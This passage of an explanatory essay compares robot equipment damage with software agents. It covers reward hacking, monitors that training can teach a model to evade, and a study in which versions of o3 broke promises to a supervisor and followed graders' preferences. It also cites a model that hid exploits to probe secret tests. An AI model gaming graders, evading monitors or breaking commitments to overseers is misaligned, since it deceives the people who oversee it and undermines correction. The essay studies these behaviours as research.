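| Start from demonstrations | Robot arms that learned to insert plugs after one human demonstration |
| Stay in a region where mistakes do little harm | Position limits that kept a learning arm within a few centimetres of its path |
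| Let a trusted controller take over | SafeExplorer, whose fallback controllers reduced falls in simulation |
| Have a person check risky actions | HIL-SERL, in which an operator corrected the arm with a 3D mouse |

Safe exploration already had a large literature, which the 2016 paper reviewed, so the paper didn't necessarily inspire these systems. The methods share a practical advantage over a general method for avoiding side effects. Engineers only need to define a safe region, a fallback or a person's role, while a general method requires predicting everything that could go wrong and how much each outcome matters.

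Language models may now provide some of that knowledge. Amodei and colleagues suggested learning a penalty for side effects across many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A language model that checks a robot's actions against written safety rules does something similar, though less reliably than a force limit.

### The argument from robots to AI in general

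The argument that broken robots matter for other AI systems has four steps:

1. Designers leave costs out of objectives.
2. Optimisation finds behaviour that takes advantage of the omission.
3. More capable systems find more of this behaviour.
4. Capable AI therefore needs limits that don't depend on its objective.

There is good evidence for the first step. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes it in its mathematical model, where the true reward is too complex to write down exactly and the agent optimises an approximation. But designers leave some costs out on purpose. For example, the teams behind the sprinting robots in Beijing may have decided that a record was worth a crash.

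The second step holds only when the harm helps the machine score. A reward for playing football doesn't penalise tearing up the pitch either, but tearing it up doesn't produce goals. Training favoured the hard landings that broke the knee gears because they came with speed. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about selection among copies of an AI agent. If an environment rewards completing the task in every situation, selection favours copies that always complete it, whatever objectives their developers gave them.

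Little evidence from robots supports the third step. In SafeVLA-Bench's kitchen comparison, the more successful policies were neither safer nor more dangerous overall. But such policies mostly imitate demonstrations, so they have less opportunity to find gaps in a reward.

Software agents are a better test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined intermediate versions of OpenAI's language model o3. On some tests, the models looked for or read the program that graded them in up to a third of runs. A system must be able to find and understand files to do this, so greater capability makes some new exploits possible.

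### Why limits are harder to build for software agents

The fourth step works well for robots because physical damage has several convenient properties. Software agents share only some of them.

| Property | Robots and plant | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is visible | A broken gear usually stops the robot | A hidden flaw can look like finished work |
| Harm is local | Most damage stays near the machine | An agent on a network can affect other organisations |
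| Repair is cheap | Often, as with a leg that takes ten minutes to fix | Sometimes, but nobody can take back leaked data |
| Sensors can measure the danger | Force, speed and temperature | Spending and file access, but not honesty |
| A limiter needn't understand the task | A clutch slips at a set torque | True of a spending cap, but not of a check for false claims |

The robot column has exceptions, such as hidden fatigue cracks, the Andover warehouse fire and a bad policy installed on a thousand robots.

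Some limits for software agents work much like limits on a motor. An agent with a $100 spending cap can't lose $10,000, just as a joint limited to 10 newton-metres can't push harder than that. Both limits work regardless of why the system acted. But a spending cap doesn't stop an agent from reporting a failed test as a success.

For harms like this, developers often use a *monitor*, a program that reads the agent's work and flags bad behaviour, and which may itself be a language model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising whatever a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. A monitor that is useful early in training may then fail to detect cheating later.

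A mechanical clutch doesn't have this weakness, because it slips at the same torque however long the policy trains. A controller can still exploit a poor measurement, as the AI in the Trane trials did when two thermometers disagreed. Engineers can correct a thermometer by comparing it with a better one, but they have no equivalent instrument for measuring whether an AI is honest.

When a monitor detects cheating, a method proposed by Hu and colleagues confines what the model learns from the cheating to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In small models, this also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. It's unclear whether the method works as well in large ones.

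A limit also has to be one the agent can't change. The clutch in a robot's knee qualifies because the robot's policy can't remove it, but a software agent may be able to edit the program that checks it. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its submissions to obtain information about secret tests. ENPIRE's frozen motion limits guard against the same risk.

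### Language models that learn to please the grader

A *grader* is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. *Reward-seeking* is how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

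This trait is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the models' beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as articles and memos, about an invented world. In it, the grader rewards one thing and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
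2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their behaviour followed the grader's preference.

The second authority is needed because a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. If the documents describe a conflict, the model can no longer serve the other side by following the grader.

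The researchers applied this method to versions of o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
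|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's honesty depended much more on the grader than the early version's did. The 87% rate of promise-breaking was close to the late version's rate before it trained on any of the documents, so it already usually broke its promise. When its documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late version kept its promise more often than the early version did.

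Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The influence of the grader's preference grew during training, while the relative influence of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests because of how other researchers had trained it. On one style choice, this version favoured the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

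A reward-seeking model poses a different problem from a reward that omits torque. The robot footballers' policy had no information about its reward, so it broke gears in the same way whether or not anyone was measuring, and adding the missing penalty changed how the robots moved everywhere. A reward-seeking model trained with a complete grader may behave perfectly throughout training and still misbehave later, when it meets a flawed grader or concludes that nobody is grading.

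A robot with this trait would walk gently on a test bench with a torque sensor and stamp its feet everywhere else. A larger torque penalty might only teach it to walk more gently on the bench. Engineers who relied on bench tests would approve the robot and discover the problem when its gears broke. A software agent with the same trait might cause no physical damage that would reveal the problem.

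More varied training helped the footballers stay upright on a real floor, but it may also work less well here. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that variety makes reward-seeking more likely. If a model trains on ten kinds of task, a trick that suits one kind earns reward only there, while working out what the grader scores highly can earn reward in all ten.

Researchers are starting to measure such pressures directly. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during training. It aims to identify the pressures that favour harmful traits, so that developers can change the training instead of only penalising the results.

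The evidence for growing reward-seeking is still narrow. It comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model. Olmo 3 may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method needs careful tuning and that a negative result on a new model is therefore ambiguous.

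### Is equipment damage just ordinary engineering failure?

There is a strong case that broken robots are an ordinary engineering problem and that we can learn little about advanced AI from them. Milling machines crashed into clamps because of bad programs long before anyone trained a neural network. The remedies, such as a torque penalty, a clutch or a better inspection schedule, are also ordinary. The most expensive incident with a published cause, the Andover fire, started with a faulty charger. The footballers' policy had no concept of its designers, so it could not have misled them.

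Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have general causes that research can address, such as goals that a system can observe only in part. They are replying to a related objection, that bad objectives simply reflect incompetent designers. The knee gears support their reply, because other teams with similar simulators could easily make the same omission. However, Amodei and colleagues accept that developers of simple systems can often correct such problems without much harm, as happened with the gears.

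*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes the middle position that some methods from software safety engineering apply to AI but developers can't rely on them alone. This seems right. Equipment damage is not evidence that an advanced AI would deceive its developers or resist correction, so that evidence has to come from experiments on advanced models, such as the tests of o3.

Ordinary engineering succeeds with robots partly because engineers can break a few cheap parts, measure what happened and try again. A developer whose agent hides its failures can't do this as easily. Hard limits like those used on robots still work where a software agent's actions can be counted or blocked. For example, a company could give an agent that manages its accounts a spending cap and no permission to delete records, even if the agent's reward already penalises overspending and deletion.
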